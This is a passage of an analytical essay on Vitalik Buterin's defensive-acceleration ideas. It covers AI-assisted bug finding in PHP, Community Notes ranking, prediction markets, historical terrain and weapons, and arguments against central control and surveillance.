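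Owners took hundreds of sites offline on the day of the release. By 30 October, Whittaker judged that they had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. But many servers will stay exposed. Analysts detected PHP at 5.1 million internet addresses, and at least 758,000 of them (about 15 percent) were running versions too old to receive updates. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never get the fix.

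Two days after the October release, somebody publicly disclosed another flaw that could let attackers run code on PHP servers. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's developers were still preparing the fix on 19 November. Finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. Between July and late October, PHP's security team published 15 confirmed vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team sort reports, but a person still makes every decision and works on every repair.

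The problem extends well beyond PHP. In *AI Vulnerability Finding*, Schneier (2026) agreed with a social media user who calculated that 3 percent of all critical software flaws ever recorded had been discovered in the previous month. The figure is rough, and it measures discoveries rather than harm. Each discovery makes users safer only if someone fixes the flaw and users install the fix.

### Will AI favor the defender?

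Buterin expects AI to favor defenders in the long run, because developers can search their software for flaws before attackers see it.

Suppose a program has 40 exploitable flaws and an AI system has a 95 percent chance of finding each one. It will find all 40 only about 13 percent of the time (0.95⁴⁰), and an attacker needs only one that it missed. A second, independent run raises the chance of finding them all to about 90 percent, so cheap, repeated checking helps the defender a great deal. But if the system always misses the same flaws, running it again won't find them, and a better system released next year may. The PHP flaws had been in the code for more than a decade before AI helped anyone exploit them.

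Formal verification could give defenders a more lasting advantage, because a better AI system can't find a flaw that a sound proof has ruled out. It used to be too slow and costly for most software, but AI is quickly changing that. In early 2026 the Lean developer Kim Morrison built a verified file compression library in about two months, with the AI system Claude Code contributing around 650 accepted changes. Its main theorem covers compressing a file and then decompressing it, where an error could corrupt a user's data. In zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, which Buterin has cited, Yoichi Hirai describes approving new proofs by phone, at a rate of 200 to 600 changes a day. In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines an epidemic in 2042 in which personal AI assistants check proofs that privacy software works before their owners share any health data.

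The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* (2026) that this won't be enough, because a specification never captures everything people want from a program. Suppose a hospital's software lets every doctor open every patient's record. This could be a serious flaw or a deliberate choice for emergencies, and nobody can tell which by examining the code. Saxe adds that modern programs depend on programs that belong to other organizations, which don't share their code. A proof has to make assumptions about those programs, and the assumptions may be wrong.

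AI may be able to work out some of the missing rules. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports tests of four ways to use language models to look for logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. Ordinary automated tools rarely detect such bugs because they don't cause crashes. The simplest method worked best, which suggests that developers won't need elaborate systems to benefit. Somebody still has to decide whether the rule the AI inferred is the one users want.

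Buterin's argument is therefore most convincing for software that is small, critical and easy to replace, such as a cryptocurrency wallet or the program that checks a passport proof. It is much weaker for an abandoned website or a hospital scanner that nobody updates.

AI could also discover how to break an encryption method itself, and a proof that a program carries out the method correctly would not prevent this. In October 2026, Buterin warned that AI could weaken the cryptographic systems that protect digital assets and private messages, according to *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (Ishtiaque, 2026).

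### How Community Notes ranks a correction

Information defense can't use proofs to decide what is true, so it depends on combining the judgments of people who disagree. Buterin's favorite example is Community Notes, in which volunteers on X rate one another's corrections.

The basic algorithm, which Twitter published in 2022 before the company became X, counts a rating of "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then tries to predict every rating with one formula:

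predicted rating = overall average + user intercept + note intercept + (user factor × note factor)

The user intercept measures how generously a user rates notes. The two factors represent the viewpoints of the user and the note, and their product is positive when the two lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note intercept is the support that remains after accounting for the other terms, and it determines whether the note appears.

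The program searches for the values that best fit all the ratings, without any labels for which users are left-wing or right-wing. In the United States, the factor has tended to match the political divide. The program also penalizes large values, more heavily for intercepts than for factors, so a note gets a high intercept only if shared politics can't easily explain its popularity.

Suppose 80 raters lean left, with a factor of +1, and 20 lean right, with a factor of −1. The overall average is 0.30 and all the user intercepts are zero. The example ignores the penalty. Everyone on the left likes note A and nobody on the right does, while most people on both sides like note B.

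| | Average rating, left | Average rating, right | Average of all 100 | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Note B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

For note A, the formula predicts a rating of 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 1.00 from raters on the left and 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.50 = 0 from raters on the right. According to its documentation, X has usually required an intercept of at least 0.40 and at least five ratings, so note B appears and note A does not. Note A would have won a simple vote. X has since added models and checks, so a note that reaches 0.40 in the basic model can still fail.

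### Accurate, but often too late

The notes that X shows are usually accurate. In 2024 Matthew Allen and colleagues examined 205 notes about covid vaccines and judged 97.5 percent entirely accurate. That is reassuring because people disagree fiercely about the subject, but the figure doesn't account for accurate notes that X never showed.

X's Community Notes system probably leaves many helpful notes unpublished. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas studied 1.76 million notes written between January 2021 and March 2025, and found that more than 90 percent never reached the public. Some were rightly withheld, because volunteers also write notes that are wrong, trivial or argumentative. The notes that X published in 2025 took 14 days on average to appear, down from more than 100 days in 2022. A few very slow notes can inflate that average, but false posts often do most of their spreading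 within hours.

In 2025, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues measured how much this delay limits the effect of notes. They compared posts that received a note with similar posts that did not, and found that a note reduced reposts by about 46 percent after it appeared, but by only about 12 percent over the whole life of the post. These figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the reposts had already happened before the note appeared. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues had earlier found no clear fall in engagement with misleading posts after Twitter introduced the system widely, and they also suspected that notes came too late.

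To get notes out faster, X has let AI programs propose them since 2025, and human volunteers then rate them. AI can write a correction in seconds, but X still has to wait for enough people from both sides to approve it. Lowering the approval threshold would make notes appear sooner but let more partisan ones through.

Organized groups can also exploit the need for agreement. In simulations that Bao Tran Truong and colleagues published in 2025, 5 to 20 percent of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted. Blocking a note, which may be all that people hiding a scandal need, is easier than promoting a false one because the blockers only have to make the note look divisive.

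### Who controls the notes?

No editor at X approves each note, and the company publishes the code and most of the data behind the notes. Outsiders can download the ratings, run the program themselves and check the results. In 2025, Meta used X's published algorithm as the starting point for its own notes in the United States.

But X decides who may contribute to Community Notes, how the algorithm works and whether notes appear at all. In February 2025, after taking a side in a dispute over the Ukrainian president's popularity, X's owner, Elon Musk, complained that governments and established media were gaming the system and said he was working to fix it. If X changed the rules to suit its owner, outsiders might detect the change, but they couldn't reverse it. Community Notes can therefore fail the independence test despite its many contributors.

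Buterin suggests building something similar into browsers so that it covers the whole internet. Readers could then see a note even if the site objected to it. This would weaken each platform's control, but somebody would still have to run the new system, and a few companies make most browsers. Several competing sets of notes would be more independent, but people could easily choose the set that agrees with them.

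### Prediction markets

Prediction markets combine people's judgments by letting them bet on future events. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents suggests traders put the chance at about 60 percent. In Buterin's 2042 story, a market shows a 60 percent chance of at least 10,000 cases, so people know to take the outbreak seriously. In November 2023, the odds in a real market on Sam Altman's future at OpenAI helped Buterin judge which of the hourly revelations mattered.

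Prediction markets have a fairly good record of forecasting elections. Joyce Berg and colleagues compared the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls from five American presidential campaigns and found that the market was closer to the final result 74 percent of the time. The comparison favors the market, because polls measure opinion on the day they are taken, while traders try to forecast the outcome.

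Prediction markets are easiest to manipulate when few people trade in them. In an experiment reported in 2025, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi placed random bets in 817 markets on the website Manifold. The effect on prices faded but was still visible 60 days later, and markets with more traders were harder to manipulate. Buterin acknowledges that most markets attract little trading and suggests that AI programs could trade in them. That might correct prices that were set carelessly, though a manipulator could use AI too.

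A prediction market also needs someone to decide what happened. In 2025, traders on Polymarket argued over whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky had worn a suit. News organizations had called his outfit a suit, but the cryptocurrency token holders who settle such disputes ruled that he had not worn one. Markets can forecast an outcome that everyone will later recognize, such as the winner of an election. They are much less useful for a disputed shooting reported in a newspaper, because traders would be betting on what the judges will say.

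### Is agreement a kind of defense?

Participants in Pol.is write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass, but they can't reply, which gives them less opportunity to quarrel. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that win support in every group. Taiwan used it in 2015 for a public consultation about Uber, and the government drew on the results when it wrote new rules. The evidence for Pol.is comes mostly from cases like this one, in which people chose to take part. These participants may differ from the wider public, and a company or a political party can ask its supporters to join.

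Buterin has seen in Ethereum how much it matters who gets to vote. When the community argued over contentious changes in 2016 and 2017, it used a tool called Carbonvote, which weighted votes by how much of the currency each person held, so a few rich holders could dominate the result. He suggests combining several signs of membership, such as attending events and contributing to the community. Zero-knowledge proofs could also keep voters anonymous while stopping them from voting twice.

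This technology is useful, but Buterin admits that calling it defense was partly shoehorning. In *d/acc* he separates "defensive" social technology, which helps a community hold together under attack, from "progressive" social technology, which helps it make better judgments. He puts Community Notes in the defensive group and Pol.is in the progressive one, though he says very similar ideas lie behind both. He thinks prediction markets are valuable in both hostile and cooperative settings.

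The revision is an improvement because the need for protection can differ between the two settings even when the method is the same. A town that uses Pol.is to plan a park has little to defend against. If a developer pays hundreds of people to join the discussion, the town needs protection from them, which the software's ability to find agreement won't provide.

Calling agreement a form of defense also risks making people who keep disagreeing look like attackers. Early in the covid pandemic, the scientists who correctly insisted that the virus was airborne were contradicting the World Health Organization. A note supporting them might well have failed to win broad approval.

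## Does technology that favors defense make societies freer?

Buterin thinks defensive technology makes people freer as well as safer. He argues that when attacking is hard, a community can survive without a strong protector and so can govern itself, whereas when attacking is easy, people fight until somebody wins and rules everyone else. He adds that people who can protect themselves have less need to decide together whom to punish.

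In *d/acc*, Buterin calls the link between easy defense and democratic or liberal government "inherent". His historical examples give fairly good support to a more modest claim, that free communities survive more easily when they are hard to conquer. They don't show that easy defense creates freedom.

### Mountains, grassland and sea

Buterin's main example is Switzerland. Its cantons, or provinces, hold a great deal of power, voters settle major questions by referendum, and many locals don't know who the president is. In *My techno-optimism*, he gives part of the credit for the country's survival to political skill and much of the rest to its mountains. He told 80,000 Hours that the mountains protected Switzerland while the Nazis surrounded it for about four years.

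The mountains probably mattered less than he suggests. Most Swiss people live on the lower plateau, and in 1940 the army planned to retreat to the Alps and leave most of the population and industry to an invader. Germany also benefited from Swiss banks and from railway tunnels that the Swiss army could have blown up. In 1798, French troops conquered the country despite the Alps. Until then, several cantons had ruled neighboring districts as subject territories, so the mountains had protected both self-government and rule over people who were denied it.

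Buterin's contrasting example is the Eurasian steppe, the grassland that runs from eastern Europe to Mongolia. Mounted armies could cross it quickly and it offered little cover, so a leader's best protection was often to conquer the neighbors first. But open country could also help people escape. The Cossacks, many of them runaway serfs, settled on the edge of the steppe and elected their own leaders.

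Buterin's argument about the sea draws on the historian Sarah Paine, who contrasts maritime powers such as Britain with continental ones. He thinks the ideal is a place that is easy to trade with and hard to invade. In 1906, the German historian Otto Hintze argued that the sea also favors freedom because a king can turn an army against his own subjects much more easily than a fleet. Japan fits neither argument well. The sea helped protect it from Mongol invasions, but from the seventeenth century its military rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, tightly controlled foreign trade and governed for more than 250 years without anything like a democracy.

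John Gerring and colleagues (2022) tested the maritime idea across many countries and found that places close to good natural harbors tend to be more democratic. This fits Buterin's conclusion better than his explanation. Good harbors make landing easier for invaders as well as merchants, so trade and contact with outsiders probably explain more of the pattern than protection does.

### The hills of Southeast Asia

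The historian Willem van Schendel coined the name Zomia in 2002 for a highland region that includes parts of Burma, Thailand, Laos, Vietnam and southern China. About 100 million people live there. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), Scott argues that its inhabitants spent some two thousand years avoiding the valley kingdoms, which wanted them as taxpayers, soldiers and slaves.

*Zomia, Land Without State* (Delalande, 2013) explains how the terrain helped. An army could travel hundreds of kilometers along a river more easily than it could climb a few kilometers into the hills. Hill farmers moved their fields often and grew crops such as cassava, which tax collectors have trouble counting or seizing because they stay underground. Scott suggests that some groups deliberately gave up writing, because oral histories are easier to change when a group needs new allies.

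The historian Victor Lieberman challenged this account in *A zone of refuge in Southeast Asia* (2010). According to *Zomia reconsidered* (2010), a summary of the debate, he found little evidence that large numbers of people fled uphill, except perhaps in central Vietnam, and criticized Scott for making little use of Burmese sources. Scott put literacy in the region below 1 percent, for example, while Lieberman documented about 50 percent in Burma in 1800. Lieberman also pointed to the highlanders of Borneo, who moved their fields and spoke many local languages as Zomia's people did, although no predatory kingdom surrounded them. Zomia's way of life may therefore owe more to the hills than to avoiding states.

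Buterin can accept much of this, because his argument depends only on lowland armies having had trouble conquering the hills, not on the people there being refugees. But Scott's version creates a different problem for him. If the people who most disliked being ruled moved uphill, the hills gathered such people together without necessarily changing how anyone wanted to live. Giving everyone in the valleys the same protection might not have produced the same societies.

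The hill societies were also less free than Buterin's word for them, "anarchist", implies, and the terrain protected raiders as well as refugees. Scott himself writes that the Kachin, Hmong, Wa and others had both hierarchical and egalitarian groups, and that some highlanders formed alliances to capture slaves and collect tribute.

Research on civil war points to the same problem on a larger scale. James Fearon and David Laitin (2003) studied the civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. They estimated that an otherwise typical country had about a 13 percent chance of a civil war within a decade if half of it was mountainous, and about 6.5 percent if it had no mountains. Håvard Hegre and Nicholas Sambanis (2006) tried many other combinations of factors and still found that rough terrain raised the risk. Mountains make rebels hard to defeat, whether they are defending a persecuted minority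 or trying to rule the whole country. Rebels with a safe base can attack more easily, so good local defenses can lead to more fighting.

### The castle

Castles are the best counterexample to Buterin's argument. In the eleventh century, a lord with a stone tower and a few dozen soldiers could hold off a much larger army, often until the attackers ran out of food. Defense was strong and central government was weak, but the people nearby did not become free. The lord took part of their harvest, made them work his land and judged their disputes. His walls protected him from them as well as from the king.

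Castles could also help attackers. After the Normans invaded England in 1066, they built hundreds of castles to hold down the people they had conquered. During a civil war in the following century, a monk in Peterborough recorded that barons had filled the country with castles and tortured people in them for their money. Henry II became king in 1154 and demolished many castles that lords had built without permission. He did this mainly to secure his own power, but destroying these local defenses probably made ordinary people safer.

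The effects of walls depended on who controlled them. Many towns in medieval northern Italy taxed their citizens to build walls and relied on those citizens to guard them. Behind the walls, they elected councils and made their own laws. Some towns still came under the rule of a single family, but shared walls gave self-government a better chance than a private castle did.

Buterin addresses castles in only one sentence of *d/acc*, where he says he wants defense as in Switzerland and Zomia, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". He doesn't explain the difference, and the offense-defense balance can't account for it, because it favored the defender in all three cases. The most likely explanation is cost and ownership. A mountain costs nothing and shelters everybody who lives on it. The Swiss infantry of the late Middle Ages fought with pikes and halberds, which ordinary farmers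 and townsmen could afford. A castle was very expensive and belonged to one lord, and the villagers needed his protection far more than he needed any one of them.

This exception changes the argument more than Buterin acknowledges. He expects permanent protectors to emerge where attacking is easy, but the lords became protectors when attacking was hard. Strong defense preserves the power of whoever controls it, whether a self-governing canton or a baron. Making defense easier will therefore help free societies only if people can afford it and have some control over it.

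Buterin has since paid more attention to who holds control. ForkLog reports that he has urged every serious project to plan how it will keep power from concentrating inside it as carefully as it plans how to make money. He cited Lido, a service that pools Ethereum users' deposits to help run the network. Lido controlled 24 percent of all such deposits, but he thought it posed no threat because many independent operators share the work and its members govern it collectively.

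### Cheap weapons and expensive ones

Two months after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend toward despotism, while a cheap and simple weapon gives ordinary people a chance. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. He thought the American and French revolutions were possible because gunsmiths almost anywhere could make a flintlock musket. Later, smuggled rifles allowed Boers, Moroccans and Tibetans to fight for independence.

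Unlike Buterin's theory, Orwell's explains the castle, but it does not easily explain the steppe, where most herders owned a horse and a bow and still came under Genghis Khan's rule. When a common weapon also makes conquest easy, the advantage goes to whoever can gather the most armed men. Orwell seems to have seen part of this, since he thought that an atomic bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the centralized police state or plunged the world back into barbarism.

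In his posthumous *Weapons Systems and Political Stability*, the Georgetown historian Carroll Quigley distinguished the political effects of a weapon's cost from those of the offense-defense balance. He argued that weapons amateurs can afford and use favor majority rule, because the majority can then resist a minority, while weapons that only trained specialists can use favor rule by the few. He thought the offense-defense balance mostly affects the size of political units, since strong defenses allow small ones to survive. On this view, the age of castles was both decentralized and authoritarian.

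The table combines the two questions, with some modern examples that neither Quigley nor Orwell used.

| | Cheap and widely held | Expensive and held by a few |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier to defend** | Swiss pikes in mountain passes, encrypted messages. Small groups can hold out | Castles, missile shields. The owner can hold out, and others depend on the owner |
| **Easier to attack** | Steppe cavalry, homemade pathogens. Constant danger, and perhaps rule by the strongest | Royal siege cannons, bomber fleets. Large states absorb or dominate small ones |

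D/acc aims for the top left. The categories are rough, however, and cheap weapons help only the people who are allowed to have them. In the American South before the Civil War, many white men owned guns and used them in patrols that kept enslaved people from escaping. State laws generally barred enslaved people from owning guns.

Orwell's predictions also had mixed results. He expected two or three enormous states, each ruled by a small group, which might last indefinitely because they could not conquer one another. He thought subject peoples would have even less hope than before. Instead, most colonies became independent within 30 years, and many more countries became democracies while the most powerful weapons grew more expensive. Cheap rifles helped some independence movements, but so did strikes, elections and the exhaustion of the European empires. His worry about tyrannies that cannot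 be conquered still fits North Korea, which deters invaders with nuclear weapons.

Research on mass armies suggests that weapons also affect freedom by changing how much rulers need their subjects. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage (2014) examined the armies of thirteen great powers since 1600. They concluded that armies grew so large from the nineteenth century mainly because railways let governments move and supply millions of soldiers, and that precise modern weapons later made such armies less useful. Governments that needed millions of willing soldiers had a reason to offer them something in return. Swedish campaigners demanded "one man, one rifle, one vote", and nearly all Swedish men won the vote in 1909, eight years after general conscription began. But Prussia had conscription for a century while keeping a voting system that gave the rich far more influence.

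The Swedish recruits gained rights because their government depended on them, whereas Buterin's route to freedom is protection from attack. An air filter protects people without giving them that kind of bargaining power. Buterin sees a danger in robot armies, which would take it away by letting a ruler fight without anyone's consent.

### Deciding whom to punish

Buterin's argument about punishment applies to computer security as well as to armies. If computers are secure, he says, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy or put pressure on other countries to catch hackers.

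Car theft is good evidence that this can happen. European rules required electronic immobilizers, which stop an engine from starting without the right key, in new cars from 1998. In England and Wales, police-recorded vehicle thefts fell by more than 80 percent in the twenty years after their peak in the early 1990s. Most other crimes became rarer too, so immobilizers can't be the whole explanation, but the criminologists Graham Farrell and Nick Tilley credit better security with much of the fall. Fewer thefts meant fewer thieves to catch and sentence, although governments had to compel manufacturers to install the immobilizers.

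A defense that works only if most people take part can replace one dispute about compulsion with another. Covid vaccines gave governments a reason to end lockdowns, but also started an argument about whether to punish people who refused them. Austria made vaccination compulsory for adults in February 2022, then suspended the law before fining anyone.

Buterin argues that groups handle punishment badly, citing the dispute over Twitter influencers at Gitcoin Grants. The dispute began in the fourth round, in early 2020, when an account that promoted Ethereum and attacked its critics received $13,813. Buterin doubted that the account's tweets were a public good. Its supporters replied that they were rewarding years of work, not paying two months' salary.

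Buterin set out the mathematics of his remedy, negative contributions, in *Negative votes in quadratic funding*. In the simplest version, the formula subtracts the square root of each negative contribution before squaring the total. If 25 people give a project $1 each, it is entitled to 25², or $625. If five opponents then pay $1 each, this falls to 20², or $400, so $5 of opposition costs the project $225. Gitcoin tried the idea in its fifth round that spring, for media projects but not for technical ones.

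HackerNoon's *Reviewing the Gitcoin Grants Round 5* (2020), a repost of Buterin's account, reports that so few people made negative contributions that they had almost no effect on the results. Opponents of the feature were more active, and some gave money to every project that had received one. *Crypto Trends 20 April 2020* (2020), a weekly digest on a developers' forum, reminded readers that the recipients were real people. Gitcoin later wrote that the experiment "didn't fare well". The Twitter account's income still fell to $5,350, because its donors felt they had thanked it enough.

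In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin presents this as a small example of a larger pattern and mentions mob justice as the usual example of decentralized government going wrong. But no mob formed at Gitcoin, where most people declined to punish anyone and some protected the targets. The story supports his view that groups find these decisions painful, but not the stronger claim that they make them cruelly. In 2020, he still thought Gitcoin would eventually need some way to filter out bad projects. He suggested hiding negative contributions so that they caused less offense, although donors would then know less about how the money was being divided.

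No defensive tool would have settled the dispute either. Anyone who disliked the tweets could block the account, but that would not have returned money to the shared pool. Defense can replace punishment when people can shield themselves from a harm, but people who own money together still need a way to decide how to spend it.

### From mountains to vaccines and software

A mountain range is an unusual defense because nobody makes it, owns it or can switch it off, whereas most technologies have a supplier. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that some vaccines need such complicated ingredients that only two or three places can make them, and he hoped for simpler ones that a "bio printer" could produce in every village. Both kinds might protect a patient equally well, but a village that depends on a distant factory has to stay on good terms with whoever runs it, as medieval villagers did with their lord.

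A village that makes its own vaccines is no harder to conquer or tax, because vaccines only protect against disease. They can spare people some restrictions, but they can't protect a community from invaders as the Alps protected the Swiss.

Encryption is closer to mountains in that it can protect people with little money from a powerful government. It costs almost nothing to copy, and a person with a cheap phone can use it to keep secrets. Its protection is narrower, though, since the police can still arrest the phone's owner. That protection may also be temporary. Zomia's people kept their independence for centuries, but Delalande notes that governments absorbed the hills after about 1950, once modern technology let them overcome distance and rough ground. Software defenses could lose their advantage much faster, because one new method of attack can work against millions of devices at once.

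AI falls on both sides of Orwell's division. A small model on a laptop is cheap and widely available, like his rifle, but the most capable models are more like his battleships because developers need enormous data centers to train them. If protection against attacks that use powerful AI requires equally powerful AI, most people will have to get that protection from a company or a government.

Defenses that protect a community from a distant tyrant can also stop outsiders from helping people oppressed within it. Buterin concedes in *My techno-optimism* that when central power is far away, "local hegemons" may be free to steal and oppress. Swiss women gained the vote in national elections in 1971, but the men of the small canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden kept excluding them from cantonal votes, and did so again at an open-air assembly in April 1990. The canton's women gained the cantonal vote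 because Switzerland's highest court, which still had authority over the canton, overruled the men that November.

Powerful people can use refuges too. Delalande compares the hills of Zomia to modern tax havens, where the rich escape obligations that their neighbors can't avoid. Similarly, privacy software can shelter a violent husband as well as the wife planning to leave him.

It matters for d/acc whether a defense protects individuals or only the community they live in. An individual who controls her phone, money and medical care has some protection from her neighbors as well as from the state. A community that controls them for her may resist outsiders well and still treat her badly. It also matters whether she can leave, which a medieval serf could not legally do. Buterin wants technology to protect both people and communities, but he doesn't say which should come first when a community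 uses its defenses against one of its members.

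## Why does d/acc reject central control as a safeguard?

Buterin objects to plans that make everybody's safety depend on a small group that outsiders can't check or replace. He doesn't object to courts or to government as such. A central authority can protect people's freedom as well as threaten it. The women of Appenzell Innerrhoden, for example, got their cantonal vote because a national court could overrule their neighbors. His essays contain four arguments against relying on a small group: it may create the danger itself, it may make a mistake that nobody else can correct, AI may remove the practical limits that used to hold rulers back, and most people don't seem to trust any of the bodies proposed to take charge.

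### Governments as a source of danger

Buterin suspects that government-funded research may have started the covid pandemic, but the evidence is still inconclusive. In June 2025, scientific advisers to the World Health Organization reported that most of the available evidence pointed to animals passing the virus to people. They could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not shared the information they needed. In January 2025, the CIA had judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely.

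Even proof that a laboratory accident started the pandemic would only partly support Buterin's argument. Governments fund thousands of laboratories, and no single body controls them all. The obvious response to such an accident would be to supervise the other laboratories more strictly, which means more central control over research.

In a clearer case, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores in April 1979, killing at least 66 people. The Soviet government, which had already joined the treaty banning biological weapons, blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Russia's president admitted the military's role only in 1992. The people responsible for preventing the danger had created it and controlled the evidence. But the treaty had no inspectors who could have entered the laboratory, so a stronger international body might have helped.

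### Mistakes that spread

In March 2020, the WHO said on social media that covid was not airborne. That July, 239 scientists publicly disagreed, and the organization changed its advice only gradually during 2021. Meanwhile, many governments and businesses that followed its guidance paid for disinfectant and plastic screens when they could have improved ventilation.

Japan did better. By March 2020, its scientific advisers had traced groups of infections to crowded, badly ventilated rooms, and the government told people to avoid them. Japan could do this because the WHO can only advise. A world health ministry with the power to give orders might have stopped Japan from acting on its own evidence. This supports Buterin's argument, but it favors having several independent authorities more than having none, since a national government corrected the mistake.

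Decentralized decisions can also go wrong. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors in many countries gave patients hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, because of weak studies and enthusiastic publicity. Britain's National Health Service made it possible to test treatments on thousands of patients in a single trial, RECOVERY. By June 2020, the trial had found that hydroxychloroquine did not help and that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Central organization made the trial fast, and publishing the results let doctors everywhere correct their mistakes.

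The record of vaccine mandates is mixed too. Alexander Karaivanov and colleagues found in 2022 that when Canadian provinces announced that people would need proof of vaccination to enter places such as restaurants, weekly first doses rose by more than 60 percent. But governments were slow to drop rules that no longer made sense. The United States required most foreign air travelers to be vaccinated until May 2023, more than a year after new variants had left the vaccines with little lasting protection against infection.

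Some of the damage from covid mandates may come later. The share of American kindergartners vaccinated against measles fell from about 95 percent in the 2019–20 school year to 92.5 percent in 2024–25. Resentment of the mandates probably explains part of this, though the pandemic also disrupted routine appointments. Buterin hopes better defenses will make such rules unnecessary. Until they do, covid gives more reason to put an expiry date on emergency powers than to do without them.

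### The emperor is everywhere

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin uses the Chinese proverb "the sky is high and the emperor is far away" to describe a basic fact about politics. The ruler of a large empire had to rely on local agents, who could not watch everyone and did not always obey him, so people in distant places kept some practical freedom. Modern transport made distant places easier to control, which Buterin thinks partly explains the totalitarian empires of the 1940s. He expects AI to make it easier to watch everyone as well.

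Mass surveillance used to require a large workforce. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees, or one for every 180 citizens, and a large network of informants, but they still could not read every letter or listen to every call. Buterin notes that OpenAI was serving over 100 million customers with 500 employees, or 200,000 customers for each employee. He fears that similar technology could let a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, keep tight control of an entire country.

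Serving customers is much easier than controlling them, because customers want the service. An elite would also need people to run its power stations and repair its machines, at least until robots could do those jobs. But there is already some evidence that automated surveillance works. Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests.

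Surveillance had not made protest pointless in China by late 2022. That year, crowds in several cities demonstrated against covid restrictions, and police used phone data to track down some of the participants. But within weeks the government abandoned most of the restrictions. The protests were probably one reason, along with the economic cost and officials' inability to contain the virus.

Buterin also worries that robots would obey orders that people might refuse. On the night of 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, an East German border officer, opened his gate in the Berlin Wall without orders because the crowd had grown too large to hold back safely. A robot guard might have kept it shut. Buterin says human participation has also prevented nuclear wars and saved lives during the Holocaust. He imagines a dictator who gets drunk at 10 p.m., becomes angry about insults on Twitter at 11 p.m.,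 and has robots invading a neighboring country before midnight. Human refusal is an unreliable check, since people have carried out many atrocities under orders, but Buterin is right that robots would remove it.

This seems to be the best of Buterin's four arguments, because it explains why a bargain with a central authority that was once acceptable might not be now. What to do about it is less clear. If governments refuse to create a powerful international body, a dictator can still buy cameras and robots, and other countries may be less able to stop him. The argument is a good reason to oppose mass surveillance, but a much weaker reason to oppose inspectors who visit laboratories or data centers and leave everyone else alone.

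### Nine polls

In November 2023, Buterin polled his social media followers about AI. He asked whether, if a technology were too dangerous for everyone to use freely, they would prefer a monopoly for one group or a ten-year delay for everyone. He ran nine polls across three platforms, with a corporation, a government or a multinational body as the possible monopolist. Most respondents chose the delay in every poll, by at least two to one in seven of them.

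Buterin concedes that the polls were small but thinks their uniformity makes up for it, which is only partly true. People choose to follow a co-founder of Ethereum, often because they already like decentralization, and then choose whether to answer his polls. If his followers distrust central power more than other people do, all nine results will lean the same way. A larger sample would have the same problem. In 1936, the magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to a presidential poll and predicted a comfortable win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt took 61 percent of the vote. Many of the same people may have answered several of Buterin's polls, so the nine results may not be independent.

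Respondents could not vote for several licensed companies under public supervision, which is closer to what most governments have considered. A ten-year delay for everyone would also need somebody to enforce it, even in countries that wanted to go ahead. Respondents who chose the delay may have been rejecting a monopoly on AI while accepting, perhaps without noticing, an authority strong enough to prevent AI development anywhere.

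Better samples support part of what he found. A 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. But 73 percent also wanted strong regulation. Many people apparently want to slow AI down and are willing to let a government do it. Buterin's polls are still a useful warning to anyone planning a monopoly, since the people living under it may never consent. But the polls can't show that the public rejects central safeguards in general.

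### Bostrom's case for surveillance

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that civilization may not survive without much more central control. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it unless that civilization is unusually well organized. He asks what would have happened if people could make a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A ban would have been impossible because it would have had to cover glass, metal and electricity.

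In such a world, a few malicious people would be enough to cause disaster. If one person in 10 million wanted to destroy a city, a population of 8 billion would include about 800 such people. Police who stopped 99 percent of them would still miss about eight. Bostrom concludes that preventing disaster would require policing good enough to stop almost any individual and global governance strong enough to stop any state.

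The "freedom tag," the wearable recorder that Buterin describes with unease, comes from this paper. In Bostrom's version, AI would alert a human officer if someone seemed to be building a forbidden weapon. Bostrom warns that building such a system would itself be risky, even if nobody intended to use it for tyranny. He suggests reducing that risk by requiring several independent parties to approve access to the recordings.

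Those safeguards would be hard to preserve, because whoever controlled the system could watch the people who wanted to reform it. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a world government would also make permanent tyranny more likely, because there would be no freer countries for its citizens to envy or escape to. The example of such countries has often weakened totalitarian governments. East Germans, for instance, could watch West German television.

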